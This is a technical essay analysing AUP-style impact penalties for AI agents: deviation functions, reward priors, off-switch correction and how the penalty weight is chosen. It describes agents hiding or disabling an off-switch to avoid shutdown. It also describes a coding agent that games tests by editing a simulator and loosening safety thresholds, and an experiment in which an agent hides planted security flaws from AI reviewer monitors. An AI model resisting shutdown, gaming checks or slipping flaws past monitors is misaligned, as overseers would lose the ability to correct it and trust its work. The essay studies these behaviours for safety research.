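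The two accounts differ on losses that matter to people but hardly affect what the agent can do. A robot that throws away a family's only photograph of a grandparent can still reach nearly every place and perform nearly every task. A measure of its general ability would barely change, but an agent whose prior included the wish to keep the photograph would expect a serious loss. To protect such things, the designers have to put some information about people into the auxiliary rewards. In 2019, Turner and colleagues suggested training the agent first to handle vases, then to clean and to operate the equipment, and using the attainable values it has learned for those jobs as the auxiliary set when it moves on to more ambitious tasks.

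## Why no reward prior makes a gain in ability count as harm

A reward prior can explain why an agent should avoid losing abilities. AUP also penalizes the agent for gaining them, at the same rate, which is much harder to explain.

Whether gains count as harm depends on the deviation function alone. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues write penalties of this family in the general form

$$\sum_i w_i\, f\big(V_i(s') - V_i(s)\big)$$

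where $s'$ is the baseline state, $s$ is the state the agent has brought about, and $w_i$ is the weight of goal $i$. The difference in brackets, $d$, is the agent's loss of attainable value for that goal, and it is negative if the agent has gained. The signed change uses $f(d) = d$, a decreases-only penalty uses $\max(d, 0)$, and AUP uses $|d|$. Designers can combine any of these with any set of goals. Relative reachability, which counts only decreases, could just as well count absolute changes.

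When the robot drives into the vase, it loses 0.656 on the shelf job and gains 0.073 on the charging point. The signed change is a loss of 0.583, a decreases-only penalty is 0.656, and the AUP penalty is 0.729. More generally, let $L$ be the average loss over the reward prior, with gains counted as zero, and let $G$ be the average gain, with losses counted as zero. On average, the signed change is a loss of $L - G$, the decreases-only penalty is $L$, and the absolute change is $L + G$.

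The derivation from a later correction supports only a penalty of $L - G$, the amount by which average attainable value falls. A decreases-only penalty overstates this expected loss by $G$, and AUP overstates it by $2G$. If an action improves no ability, $G = 0$ and all three penalties are equal.

### A larger choice is never worth less

Once the agent knows the true reward, it chooses a policy. Each policy determines how often the agent will visit every state from the next step onwards, with later visits discounted and chance averaged out. Let $F(s)$ be the set of all such lists of visits that the agent can bring about from state $s$. Then

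$$V_R(s) = R(s) + \max_{f \in F(s)} \sum_x f(x)\,R(x).$$

The set $F(s)$ depends only on how the world works, and the true reward only determines which list in it is best. Now suppose that another state, $s^+$, allows everything that $s$ does and more, so that $F(s^+)$ contains $F(s)$. Whichever list was best from $s$, the agent can still bring it about from $s^+$. The maximum is therefore at least as high from $s^+$, whatever $R$ is. An inequality that holds for every reward function also holds for their average, whatever their probabilities:

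$$V_{\mathcal{D}}(s^+) - \bar{R}(s^+) \;\geq\; V_{\mathcal{D}}(s) - \bar{R}(s).$$

The mean rewards appear because people may like or dislike a state for its own sake. If the two states are equally good in themselves, average attainable value is at least as high in $s^+$ under every reward prior. The result for POWER doesn't need this condition because POWER leaves out the current reward.

In the delayed specification game, raising the average attainable value at the correction always improves a policy, no matter when the correction comes. An agent that gains options without giving anything up therefore never has a positive expected loss. AUP still penalizes it, so the AUP penalty cannot be an expected loss in this game.

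The penalty also leads to different choices than the expected loss does. Suppose that the auxiliary rewards come from the reward prior. AUP then penalizes an extra option exactly when the option raises attainable value for some reward that is possible under the prior, which leaves only useless options unpenalized. An agent in the game would want exactly the options that AUP penalizes.

A reward prior could include the possibility that people dislike robots with master keys. The dislike would then lower the mean reward of every state in which the robot holds a master key, and the designers could write this into the task reward. But this is a belief about master keys, so it gives no reason to penalise ability in general.

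The proof does not depend on how likely different wishes are. It assumes that the agent will learn the true reward and then follow the best policy for it, and that the agent's actions do not affect when or whether this correction comes. Justifying a penalty on gains in ability requires dropping one of these assumptions or no longer averaging over possible rewards.

### Menus and temptation

Economists have studied the same problem in reverse, inferring people's beliefs from their choices. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered a person who chooses a set of options now and picks one option from it later. The person has a preference for flexibility if they consider every set at least as good as each of its subsets.

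Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, explain his result with the example of someone who picks a menu months before the dinner. If she knew exactly what she would feel like eating, a menu of fish and steak could not be better than both fish alone and steak alone. If she does strictly prefer the longer menu to each of the shorter ones, she must be unsure of her future tastes. Kreps proved that a person acts as if unsure in this way whenever her rankings are consistent, she has a preference for flexibility, and a dish that adds nothing to a menu also adds nothing to any longer version of it. There is then a list of possible future tastes $s$ for which she ranks each menu $x$ by

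$$V(x) = \sum_{s} \max_{b \in x} U(b, s)$$

where $U(b,s)$ is how good dish $b$ is for someone with taste $s$, multiplied by however much weight that taste has.

Kreps's formula for the value of a menu has the same form as average attainable value, with dishes in place of policies and tastes in place of reward functions. His theorem infers a prior over tastes from a person's choices between menus, and a derivation of AUP would have to do the same for reward functions. But adding a dish never lowers the maximum for any taste, so no set of future tastes can explain why someone would strictly prefer the shorter menu.

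To describe such people too, Dekel and colleagues let menus contain lotteries over dishes and dropped the assumption that flexibility never hurts. If the person's preferences obey a version of the independence axiom from expected utility theory, the formula above still works, except that some future tastes may have negative weights. They also proved that all the weights are positive if the person never minds a longer menu.

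A taste with a negative weight is one that the person would rather not be able to satisfy. The standard example is temptation. Suppose a dieter expects to value a healthy snack at 3 and a sweet one at 2 when the time comes, and this taste has a weight of 1. She also has a craving, with a weight of −1, that rates the healthy snack 0 and the sweet one 2. A menu with only the healthy snack is worth $3 - 0 = 3$. A menu with both is worth $3 - 2 = 1$, because she would still eat the healthy snack but would have to resist the sweet one. Dekel and colleagues mention two more reasons to prefer a short menu which, like temptation, are different from doubt about what one will want: a commitment can be useful in dealing with other people, and a long menu takes effort to think through.

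In Kreps's original setting, a theorist can sometimes describe the same preferences with two different lists of tastes, so that a taste with a negative weight in one description has a positive weight in the other. Dekel and colleagues show that lotteries fix the signs, but the probabilities can still vary. A wish for flowers that is worth 50 with probability 0.1 leads to the same choices as one worth 25 with probability 0.2.

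The preferences AUP implies are stranger than a dieter's because, for each auxiliary reward, more ability is good up to the no-op level and bad beyond it. Dekel and colleagues show that this cannot happen under their independence axiom, under which each taste makes the person want either flexibility in every comparison or commitment in every comparison. The axiom requires that someone who prefers $x$ to $y$ also prefers a coin toss between $x$ and $z$ to a coin toss between $y$ and $z$.

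AUP violates this because its Q-values average over chance before the formula takes the absolute value. Suppose the no-op leaves the agent with an attainable value of 0.5 for its only auxiliary reward. AUP then penalises a certain fall to 0.3 more than staying at 0.5. But if each outcome instead has a 50% chance, with 0.9 as the alternative, the averages are 0.6 and 0.7. AUP now penalises the gamble that includes 0.3 less, because its average is closer to 0.5. A fair coin toss between 0.1 and 0.9 averages exactly 0.5, so AUP does not penalise it, even though either result changes the agent's ability a great deal.

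### Moving between two rooms

The three deviation functions can disagree even when the agent's general ability stays the same. Suppose a robot is in one of two rooms, each with $n$ states where it can settle, and the door between them is about to lock permanently. All rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If we ignore travel time, the robot's attainable value per step is the highest reward in its room. We write $M$ for the highest reward in its current room and $M'$ for the highest in the other.

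Both averages are $n/(n+1)$, so the expected signed change from moving is zero. To find the expected absolute change, note that the difference between two numbers is twice the larger one minus their sum. The larger of $M$ and $M'$ is the highest of $2n$ draws, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,|M - M'| = 2\cdot\frac{2n}{2n+1} - \frac{2n}{n+1} = \frac{2n}{(2n+1)(n+1)}.$$

With ten states in each room, this is about 0.087. By symmetry, half of it comes from true rewards for which the new room is worse, so a penalty that counts only decreases would be 0.043.

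The table adds two actions for comparison. In the first, the robot starts with access to both rooms and locks itself out of one. In the second, it starts locked in one room and unlocks the door to the other.

| Action, with $n = 10$ | Signed change (expected loss) | Decreases only | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock itself out of one of two open rooms | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Move for good from one room to the other | 0 | 0.043 | 0.087 |
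| Unlock the door to a second room | −0.043 | 0 | 0.043 |

AUP penalizes the robot as much for opening a room as for closing one, and twice as much for exchanging one room for another just like it. A decreases-only penalty is right for closing a room but too high for the exchange, because it counts the wishes that the robot can now serve less well without offsetting them against those it can now serve better.

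If a designer thinks the robot should stay where it is because people have arranged the present room to suit them, the prior can include that belief. The present room's rewards are then higher on average, so moving has a positive expected loss even with the signed change, and the absolute value isn't needed.

Exchanges of this kind may be very common outside gridworlds. Lindner and colleagues point out that many real environments are chaotic, so an agent may change the weather just by moving around. People usually don't mind such changes, but they would mind a hurricane. If a penalty treats both alike, a high weight stops the agent from acting at all and a low one allows serious damage. With signed changes, a reshuffle that helps some goals and hinders others cancels out over the prior, while widespread destruction does not. With absolute changes, both the reshuffle and the destruction add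 to the penalty.

Lindner and colleagues also object that side effects can be positive, and conclude that a deviation measure needs some notion of which effects are valuable. Suppose a robot's auxiliary values add up to 1 when the lift works and 0.8 when it doesn't. Breaking or mending the lift changes this total by 0.2. AUP divides the change by SCALE, the total before the robot acts, so it penalizes mending the lift (0.2/0.8, or 25%) more than breaking it (0.2/1, or 20%).

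### The off-switch

Turner and colleagues defended the absolute value by arguing that people must remain able to correct the agent. In their example, an agent in a factory predicts that someone will shut it down if it does nothing, and it could hide to prevent this. Hiding improves its prospects for every auxiliary reward compared with being switched off, so a decreases-only penalty would not penalise hiding at all, while the absolute value would penalise it heavily. The absolute value also penalises an agent for shutting itself down when nobody was going to do so, which they also wanted.

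However, an agent that solves the delayed specification game would hide to avoid being switched off. It can collect no reward once it is off, and in the game the announcement of the true reward reaches it whatever it does, so staying on can only help it. The argument for the absolute value concerns agents that can escape correction, which the game assumes is impossible.

Penalising gains is also not enough to make an agent accept shutdown. Suppose an off-switch takes effect unless the agent disables it within two time steps. AUP's basic formula compares disabling the switch now with doing nothing for *one* step and then pursuing the auxiliary reward as well as possible. For almost any reward, the agent then does best by disabling the switch at the next step, so doing nothing for one step hardly lowers the Q-value. By Turner and colleagues' figures, the penalty for disabling the switch is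 only 1 when the auxiliary reward is 1 per step while the agent is on. If the formula instead compared disabling the switch with being shut down, the penalty would be $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at their default discount factor.

Their remedy is a rollout. The agent uses a model of the world to predict two sequences of events, one in which it takes the action and then does nothing for several steps, and one in which it does nothing throughout. It then compares the auxiliary values at the end of the two sequences, when the agent is on in one and off in the other. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) instead compare the sequences at every later step, because a comparison at one step misses anything that happens afterwards.

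Turner and colleagues tested these choices by changing one part of AUP at a time, in five gridworlds:

- In *Options*, the agent should not push a crate into a corner.
- In *Damage*, it should not bump into a person who is walking back and forth.
- In *Correction*, it should not disable an off-switch. It cannot reach its goal before the switch takes effect, so the best outcome is that it shuts down with its task unfinished.
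- In *Offset*, it should rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back afterwards.
- In *Interference*, it should not block a pallet that is on its way to a person.

Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model and used rollouts. The model-free agent learned by trial and error and used the basic one-step formula. The standard agent had no penalty.

| Agent | Penalises gains | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
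|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with rollouts | yes | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, model-free | yes | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, decreases only | no | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | no | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
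| Standard | no | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Only two agents passed *Correction*. Both penalise gains, use rollouts, and compare the agent with what would happen if it did nothing. The starting-state agent compares its abilities with those it had at the start, when it was running, so staying on does not count as a change. This agent and the model-free agent left the switch alone only when the penalty weight was above 1. At such a weight, an AUP agent also never completes a task that ends the episode, because ending the episode removes all its auxiliary value, and the penalty for that exceeds the reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

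The decreases-only agent differs from full AUP only in its deviation function, and its results differ only in *Correction*, where the agent has to let somebody switch it off. These experiments therefore support using the absolute value in that situation alone. Counting losses was enough in the tests with crates, people, vases and pallets. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and absolute changes. If so, the choice of goals has little effect on the results.

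### The test without an absolute value

Turner and colleagues tested the deviation function again in an appendix to their 2022 paper by removing the absolute value from AUP. They ran the new agent in *Options* and *Damage*, with 20 random auxiliary rewards and a weight of 0.01. It followed the same policies as ordinary AUP until the correction, so it received the same scores.

The formula in the appendix is

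$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{i} \Big(Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\text{no-op})\Big),$$

with brackets added for clarity, where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of auxiliary rewards. It subtracts gains in ability and adds losses, the reverse of what their own Proposition 3.3 recommends. An agent with this reward would earn a bonus for trapping the crate in the corner, which is also the quickest way to its goal. It is hard to see how such an agent could have behaved like AUP, which leaves the crate free. The sign may be a misprint, but the name that Turner and colleagues give the reward, a "power penalty", suggests that they did mean to penalise gains.

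If the agent had the opposite sign, the result is unsurprising. The side effects in these two gridworlds are mainly losses of ability, which all three deviation functions treat the same way, and the decreases-only agent had already passed both tests in 2019. The appendix does not report a run in *Correction*, where removing the absolute value should matter.

### Assuming the worst

A designer could keep the absolute value by giving up averages and preparing for the worst case instead. For any number $x$,

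$$-|x| = \min_{-1 \leq \sigma \leq 1} \sigma x.$$

Write $\Delta_i$ for the change in the agent's ability to pursue auxiliary reward $R_i$, compared with the no-op. Leaving out SCALE, we can then write AUP's reward as

$$\min_{\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots}\Big[R(s,a) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma_i \Delta_i\Big]$$

where each $\sigma_i$ lies between −1 and 1. It is as if an adversary watched the agent act and then decided, for each ability, whether it helps people or harms them. If the agent has gained the ability, the adversary makes it harmful, and if the agent has lost it, the adversary makes it useful. If every $\sigma_i$ were 1, the formula would contain the bonus for ability that the delayed specification game supports.

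This is much more pessimistic than fearing the worst about what people want. Dekel and colleagues mention a person who judges a menu by the lowest satisfaction it could give her under any of her possible tastes. The corresponding agent would maximise $\min_R V_R(s)$, the attainable value for the least favourable true reward. Extra options cannot lower any of the attainable values, so they cannot lower the smallest one, and even this agent would never give anything up to avoid a gain in ability.

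Adding negated rewards to the prior doesn't help either. If the true reward is $-R_i$, extra options will help an agent that learns this to pursue $-R_i$. For $\sigma_i$ to be −1, the agent must use its ability to pursue $R_i$ when people want the opposite. The adversary therefore has to control whether the agent will pursue what people want, which the correction was supposed to determine.

The adversary can also change its choice at every step. Suppose a robot picks up a master key and later puts it back. AUP penalizes the robot for gaining the ability and then for losing it. If the adversary had to decide only once whether the key was harmful, one of these changes would count in the robot's favour, and the two would cancel apart from discounting.

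Worst-case reasoning is a reasonable way to decide when nobody can assign probabilities, but it does not supply a hidden prior. Any probability distribution over the $\sigma_i$ replaces each one by its average, $\bar\sigma_i$, so the penalty becomes a signed change again. A positive average makes gains good and losses bad, and a negative average does the reverse, so no average makes both bad.

### An agent that keeps the wrong reward

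The other way to defend a penalty on gains is to drop the assumption that the agent will eventually pursue the true reward. An agent that keeps its proxy reward will use a new option whenever that option scores highest on the proxy, which does harm if the option is bad under the true reward. The proof about larger sets of options no longer applies, because the agent maximizes the proxy instead of the true reward.

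Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. An agent that can change the thresholds will loosen them to reduce outages, and one that can edit the simulator will make sure the code still passes. The result may be a catastrophic blackout. An agent without these abilities would have to improve its score some other way, perhaps by preventing faults.

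Marklund and colleagues compare a capable agent, which knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy, with a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. They assume that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, as in the prior that AUP's random rewards imply, and that the outcomes of ignorant policies are much better than arbitrary outcomes. They prove that the proxy must then contain a minimum amount of information about the true reward, or the capable agent will fall below a chosen safety threshold. This minimum grows as individual outcomes become harder to bring about. They suggest that it could be millions or billions of terabytes for the coding agent.

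They then show that a weaker agent can do better. Instead of maximising the proxy outright, this agent chooses a probability distribution $P$ over policies to maximise

$$\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim P}\big[\hat{f}(\pi)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

where $\hat{f}(\pi)$ is the expected proxy reward of policy $\pi$, and $P_0$ spreads its probability evenly over the best of the ignorant policies. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far $P$ has moved from $P_0$. At $\theta = 0$ the agent simply follows $P_0$, and as $\theta$ grows it optimises the proxy harder. The solution multiplies the probability of each policy by $e^{\theta \hat{f}(\pi)}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

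Take a very poor proxy, made up of a small multiple $\eta$ of the true reward plus random noise. As $\theta$ rises from zero, the expected true reward at first rises at the rate

$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}_{\pi \sim P_0} f^*(\pi)\right]$$

where $f^*(\pi)$ is the expected true reward of policy $\pi$. The noise drops out because it is as likely to favour a good policy as a bad one. The rate is positive as long as some of the ignorant policies are sometimes better than others, so a little optimisation is better than none, even if the proxy contains almost no information. Under the conditions of the earlier theorem, a great deal of optimisation is worse than none. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law.

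Limiting an agent's capability can therefore raise the expected true reward, and a belief that nobody will correct the agent is a coherent reason to penalise gains. But this falls short of deriving AUP. The theorem limits how far the agent's behaviour moves from an ignorant policy, and attainable values do not appear in it. It establishes that a suitable $\theta$ and proxy exist, but it does not give designers a way to find the right amount of optimisation.

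The belief also removes the reason to penalise losses of ability. Keeping options open was valuable because a corrected agent would use them well. If the agent will pursue the wrong reward forever, people may be better off when it loses abilities, and a penalty that matched this belief would reward it for losing them. Marklund and colleagues suggest continually updating the proxy as an alternative to limiting capability. AUP's iterated game assumes such updates from the start.

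A designer might think there is some chance that people will correct the agent and some chance that they will not. If the benefit in one case and the harm in the other are both proportional to the change in ability, the overall effect has the sign of the larger expected effect, as with the average of $\sigma_i$. Losses and gains in ability can both be bad only if the effects are nonlinear. For example, the benefit of extra ability might level off while the harm from misuse keeps growing. An intermediate level of ability would then serve people best, and a change from that level in either direction would make them worse off.

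AUP has a peak of this kind, but it always puts the peak at the level the agent would have if it did nothing, so the peak's position depends on the agent. If two robots work in the same building and only one has a master key, AUP would penalize that robot for giving up its key and the other for getting one. A belief about how much access a robot should have could justify at most one of these penalties.

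## What the penalty's weight and units assume

No reward prior explains the absolute value in AUP's penalty. But if we replace it with a signed change and add a few assumptions, the penalty exactly matches the delayed specification game. The weight $\lambda$ then depends only on the correction rate and the discount factor, although Turner and colleagues loosely read it in 2019 as a belief about how wrong the proxy reward may be.

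### Matching the weight to the correction rate

We assume that rewards depend only on the state, that the auxiliary rewards are a large sample from the reward prior, and that the proxy reward equals the mean reward. We also assume that the state changes only when the agent acts, so a no-op leaves it unchanged. We leave out SCALE and make the penalty $\lambda$ times the average of $Q_R(s,\text{no-op}) - Q_R(s,a)$. This penalizes actions that reduce the agent's abilities and rewards actions that increase them.

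If action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, then $Q_R(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma V_R(s')$, while $Q_R(s,\text{no-op}) = R(s) + \gamma V_R(s)$. The average difference is

$$\gamma\left[V_{\mathcal{D}}(s) - V_{\mathcal{D}}(s')\right].$$

Over a sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, most of these differences cancel. The value of $s_3$, for example, counts in the agent's favour at the step that leads into $s_3$ and against it at the next step. Because of discounting, the earlier bonus is slightly larger than the later charge. If the agent plans with a discount factor $g$, the penalties contribute

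$$-\lambda\gamma\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} g^i\left[V_{\mathcal{D}}(s_i) - V_{\mathcal{D}}(s_{i+1})\right] = -\lambda\gamma V_{\mathcal{D}}(s_0) + \lambda\gamma(1-g)\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} g^{i-1}V_{\mathcal{D}}(s_i).$$

The agent cannot change the term for $s_0$. What remains is a bonus for the average attainable value of every state it visits, which is also what Theorem 2.9 recommends. In the theorem, $g = (1-p)\gamma$ and each state's bonus has the weight $p/(1-p)$, so the bonuses add up to

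$$p\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} g^{i-1}V_{\mathcal{D}}(s_i).$$

The two sums are equal when $\lambda(1-g) = p$, or

$$\lambda = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)\gamma}.$$

An agent that uses this weight and plans with the discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$ solves the game. The table gives the weight for $\gamma = 0.99$, next to the weight in Proposition 3.3.

| Correction rate $p$ | Average wait (steps) | Weight in Proposition 3.3 | $\lambda$ |
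|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.92 |

Turner and colleagues write that Proposition 3.3 "helps explain the role of the AUP penalty coefficient", but the weight in the proposition differs from AUP's coefficient. Proposition 3.3 penalizes a loss at every step until the correction, while AUP penalizes it only once, so at a correction rate of 0.01 AUP needs a weight about 50 times larger to give the same total. For a broken vase that would have been worth 5 at the correction, AUP's single penalty is $0.50 \times 0.99 \times 5 \approx 2.5$, which matches the total of the per-step penalties.

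The weight $\lambda$ is the average of $\gamma^{t-1}$, where $t$ is the step at which the correction comes. It therefore measures the value, one step after the action, of an ability that the agent will need only at the correction. So $\lambda$ never exceeds 1, and equals 1 only if the correction is certain to come at the next step. A higher weight would penalize the agent more for losing an ability than the ability could be worth to it.

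The penalty also treats temporary losses correctly. Suppose $p = 0.01$, and the robot blocks a corridor and clears it ten steps later. It receives the full penalty when it blocks the corridor, then an equal reward when it clears it, discounted by a factor of $0.9801^{10} \approx 0.82$. The net penalty is 18% of the penalty for blocking the corridor for good, which is the correct amount for the risk that the correction comes while the corridor is blocked.

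If the penalty discounted the value of the next state by the agent's own factor $g$, the bonus and charge would cancel completely, and the penalty would not change the best policy. Adding rewards of that kind, known as reward shaping, can still speed up learning. Turner and colleagues suspected that the AUP penalty was partly acting as reward shaping in SafeLife, where one set of penalised agents earned 98% of the usual reward and learned faster than agents without a penalty.

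### What changes in the real AUP

Because the penalty uses the absolute value, clearing a corridor the robot has blocked adds to the total penalty instead of reducing it. The total for a temporary obstruction is therefore 182% of the penalty for a permanent one, instead of 18%.

SCALE is a problem even with signed changes, because it divides the penalty for a loss and the bonus for reversing it by different amounts. In the earlier example, breaking the lift brings a 20% penalty and mending it would bring a 25% bonus, so the robot could gain by breaking and mending the lift over and over. When changes are small, the scaled penalties add up to roughly a bonus for the logarithm of average attainable value. A fall from 100 to 90 then gets the same penalty as a fall from 10 to 9, although the expected loss is ten times as large. An agent that can already do a great deal is also penalized less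 than a weaker agent for the same gain in ability.

In an environment that changes on its own, the agent can gain extra reward in a similar way without SCALE. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt. If the robot takes it off at the last moment, it earns a bonus, because doing nothing would have broken the vase. Putting the vase back at the start of the belt incurs almost no penalty, since the robot can still rescue it, so the robot can collect the bonus repeatedly. In the delayed specification game, an intact vase is worth the same however often the robot has saved it. A rollout that predicts the fall would remove most of the extra reward by penalizing the robot when it puts the vase back. Using the absolute value removes it too, but only by penalizing the rescue itself.

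AUP agents also plan with the discount factor they use for the auxiliary rewards. The calculation requires the smaller factor $(1-p)\gamma$, and the two are equal only if no correction ever occurs.

### How researchers choose the weight

In practice, designers choose $\lambda$ by trying different weights and looking at how the agent behaves. If $\lambda$ described the timing of a correction, they could instead calculate it from an estimate of how long a correction usually takes. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, subtracted a multiple $\mu$ of the agent's impact from its utility, where $\mu$ sets how important low impact is relative to the agent's goal. They also recommended limiting the utility from the task, so that a huge gain could not outweigh the penalty for a huge impact.

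The default weight $\lambda$ in the 2019 AUP experiments was 0.67, with $\gamma = 0.996$. If we ignore SCALE and the absolute value, these values correspond to one correction in about 124 steps, but the episodes lasted at most 20 steps. Turner and colleagues found that the agent began to cause side effects in *Options* when $\lambda$ was small. They suggested starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent becomes effective, which should reduce the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough.

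Lindner and colleagues object that this procedure can fail, because designers who lower $\lambda$ in fixed steps may jump straight from a weight at which the agent does nothing to one at which it is unsafe. They cite Armstrong and Levinstein's warning that the range of useful weights can be very small and hard to find safely. The range was not very wide in SafeLife, where the default weight reached 0.1 by the end of training. Agents whose weight rose to 0.5 were more cautious, and agents with still higher weights stopped moving.

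For relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure of the designers' true preferences, which the agent never saw. This is a fair way to compare penalties at their best, but designers who had such a measure for a real task could use it as the reward.

The future-task method weights its auxiliary reward by $\beta$. In most of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, the current task and the future task each give a reward of 1. A $\beta$ of 1 then corresponds to a person who will set one more task and cares about it as much as the current one. A $\beta$ of 1,000 means that the next task is a thousand times as important, or that a thousand equally important tasks will follow, each starting from the state the current task leaves behind. A household robot might well have a thousand jobs ahead of it, so high values are not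 absurd.

But Krakovna and colleagues chose $\beta$ by testing how well the agent did its current task, not by estimating how many tasks would follow. They tried eight values between 0.3 and 1,000 and kept the largest at which the agent still earned the full reward, or at least 90% of it for agents with a neural network. The chosen value therefore depends on how much damage the task makes unavoidable. Suppose that completing a task pays 1 and inevitably lowers average attainable value by 0.02, and ignore discounting. The agent completes the task only if $\beta$ is below 50, so the researchers would choose 30, the next value down on their list. If the unavoidable damage were 0.002, they would choose 300. If $\beta$ is read as a belief about how important future tasks are, they become ten times as important in the second case only because the current task does less harm.

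The rule makes the agent as cautious as it can be while still doing its job. It also assumes the job is worth doing. For a very destructive task, the designers would keep lowering $\beta$ until the agent carried it out, even though a person with important plans for later might want the agent to refuse.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent is working. They object that AUP has no principled way to choose $\lambda$ to meet a safety target. In their method, the designers set a target rate $\alpha$ for harmful decisions, and the weight changes after each decision:

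$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is 1 if the decision was harmful and 0 if not, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments to $\lambda$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.3$, one harmful decision raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless decisions therefore offset one harmful decision, which keeps the rate of harmful decisions near one in 20.

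In a test on 300 programming problems, a coding agent offered several solutions to each. The researchers had secretly told it to hide a security flaw in about half of the most thorough ones. The penalty measured how far ten weaker AI reviewers' scores for a solution differed from their scores for a minimal one. With no penalty, 55% of the selected solutions contained a planted flaw. With targets of 5%, 10% and 20%, the rates were 5.0%, 9.7% and 17.0%.

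The weight that achieves this depends on how much the agent gains from harmful actions and how clearly the reviewers' scores distinguish those actions from the minimal solution, not on a belief about what people want or when they will say so. Of the interpretations that Lindner and colleagues list, the closest is constrained optimisation, in which the designers choose a limit and $\lambda$ takes the value that keeps the agent within it. However, somebody has to notice each harmful decision after the fact. When the loss is permanent, the higher weight comes too late to save the first vase, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

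*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks its AUP-style penalty above the task instead of choosing a weight. This ranking acts like a $\lambda$ with no upper limit, which no correction rate justifies. Its one advantage is that nobody has to decide how many units of task reward a unit of penalty is worth.

### Why the weight depends on units

Turner and colleagues' 2022 experiments used $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.996$. Under the formula, this weight corresponds to an average wait of about 25,000 steps before a correction. But the researchers corrected the agent at step 10, and an average wait of ten steps would require a $\lambda$ of about 0.97.

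But they had also multiplied the task reward by $1-\gamma$, or 0.004, because in these experiments the agent could collect it at every step it spent on the goal. Dividing the whole formula by 0.004 restores the original task reward without changing the agent's choices, but the weight is then 2.5, which is too high for any correction rate. So the same agent seems either to expect a correction in the distant future or to fit no correction rate at all, depending on which version of the task reward we take to be in the same units as the auxiliary rewards.

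As Lindner and colleagues point out, $\lambda$ generally has to convert the units of the penalty into those of the task reward. Suppose the designers think that the errors in their proxy reward are $c$ times as large as the auxiliary rewards. If we compute attainable values for the errors alone, as AUP does, they are also $c$ times as large, and the right weight becomes

$$\lambda = \frac{c\,p}{1-(1-p)\gamma}.$$

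This partly justifies the loose reading from 2019, since designers who expect larger errors should use a larger $\lambda$. It also allows weights above 1. But a weight of 0.5 could now mean either large errors and a late correction or small errors and an early one.

### Probability and loudness

The same difficulty arises within the reward prior. Multiplying a reward function by 10 leaves its best policy unchanged, because every policy's total reward is multiplied by the same factor, but it makes that reward function count ten times as much in the average, as if it had become ten times as likely.

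Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014), in *Loudness*, analysed this problem in a short technical note for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that works on AI safety. They consider an agent that is unsure which of several sets of preferences it should follow. Each set is consistent enough for a utility function $u_m$ to represent it, but doubling $u_m$ or adding a constant gives a function that represents the same preferences equally well. They therefore stretch or shrink each function until it runs from 0 to 1, and keep its original range, $\text{scale}(u_m)$, as a separate number. The agent's choices then depend only on the rescaled functions and on the products

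$$L(m) = \frac{P(m)\,\text{scale}(u_m)}{\sum_k P(k)\,\text{scale}(u_k)}$$

where $P(m)$ is the probability that the preferences $m$ are the right ones. They call $L(m)$ the *loudness* of $m$.

For example, suppose a robot thinks there is a 90% chance that its principal cares only about a polished floor, worth up to 1 unit, and a 10% chance that the principal cares only about flowers in the vase, worth up to 50. Multiplying each probability by the corresponding worth gives 0.9 and 5, so the flowers have a loudness of $5/5.9$, or about 85%. A second robot that is 85% sure about the flowers, and thinks the floor and the flowers would each be worth up to 1 unit, makes the same choices. The result covers whole strategies, including asking a question and then acting on the answer, so we cannot tell the two robots apart even by which questions they ask.

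Loudnesses add up to 1, as probabilities do, but they are not degrees of belief, and a different method of rescaling would give different numbers. Fallenstein and Stiennon consider the objection that people have useful intuitions about probabilities and should keep them separate from the strength of preferences. They reply that it is much less clear whether people have intuitions about how strong one possible set of preferences is compared with another. If an agent learns someone's preferences only from that person's choices, those choices don't determine whether the preferences would be twice as strong under one hypothesis as under another.

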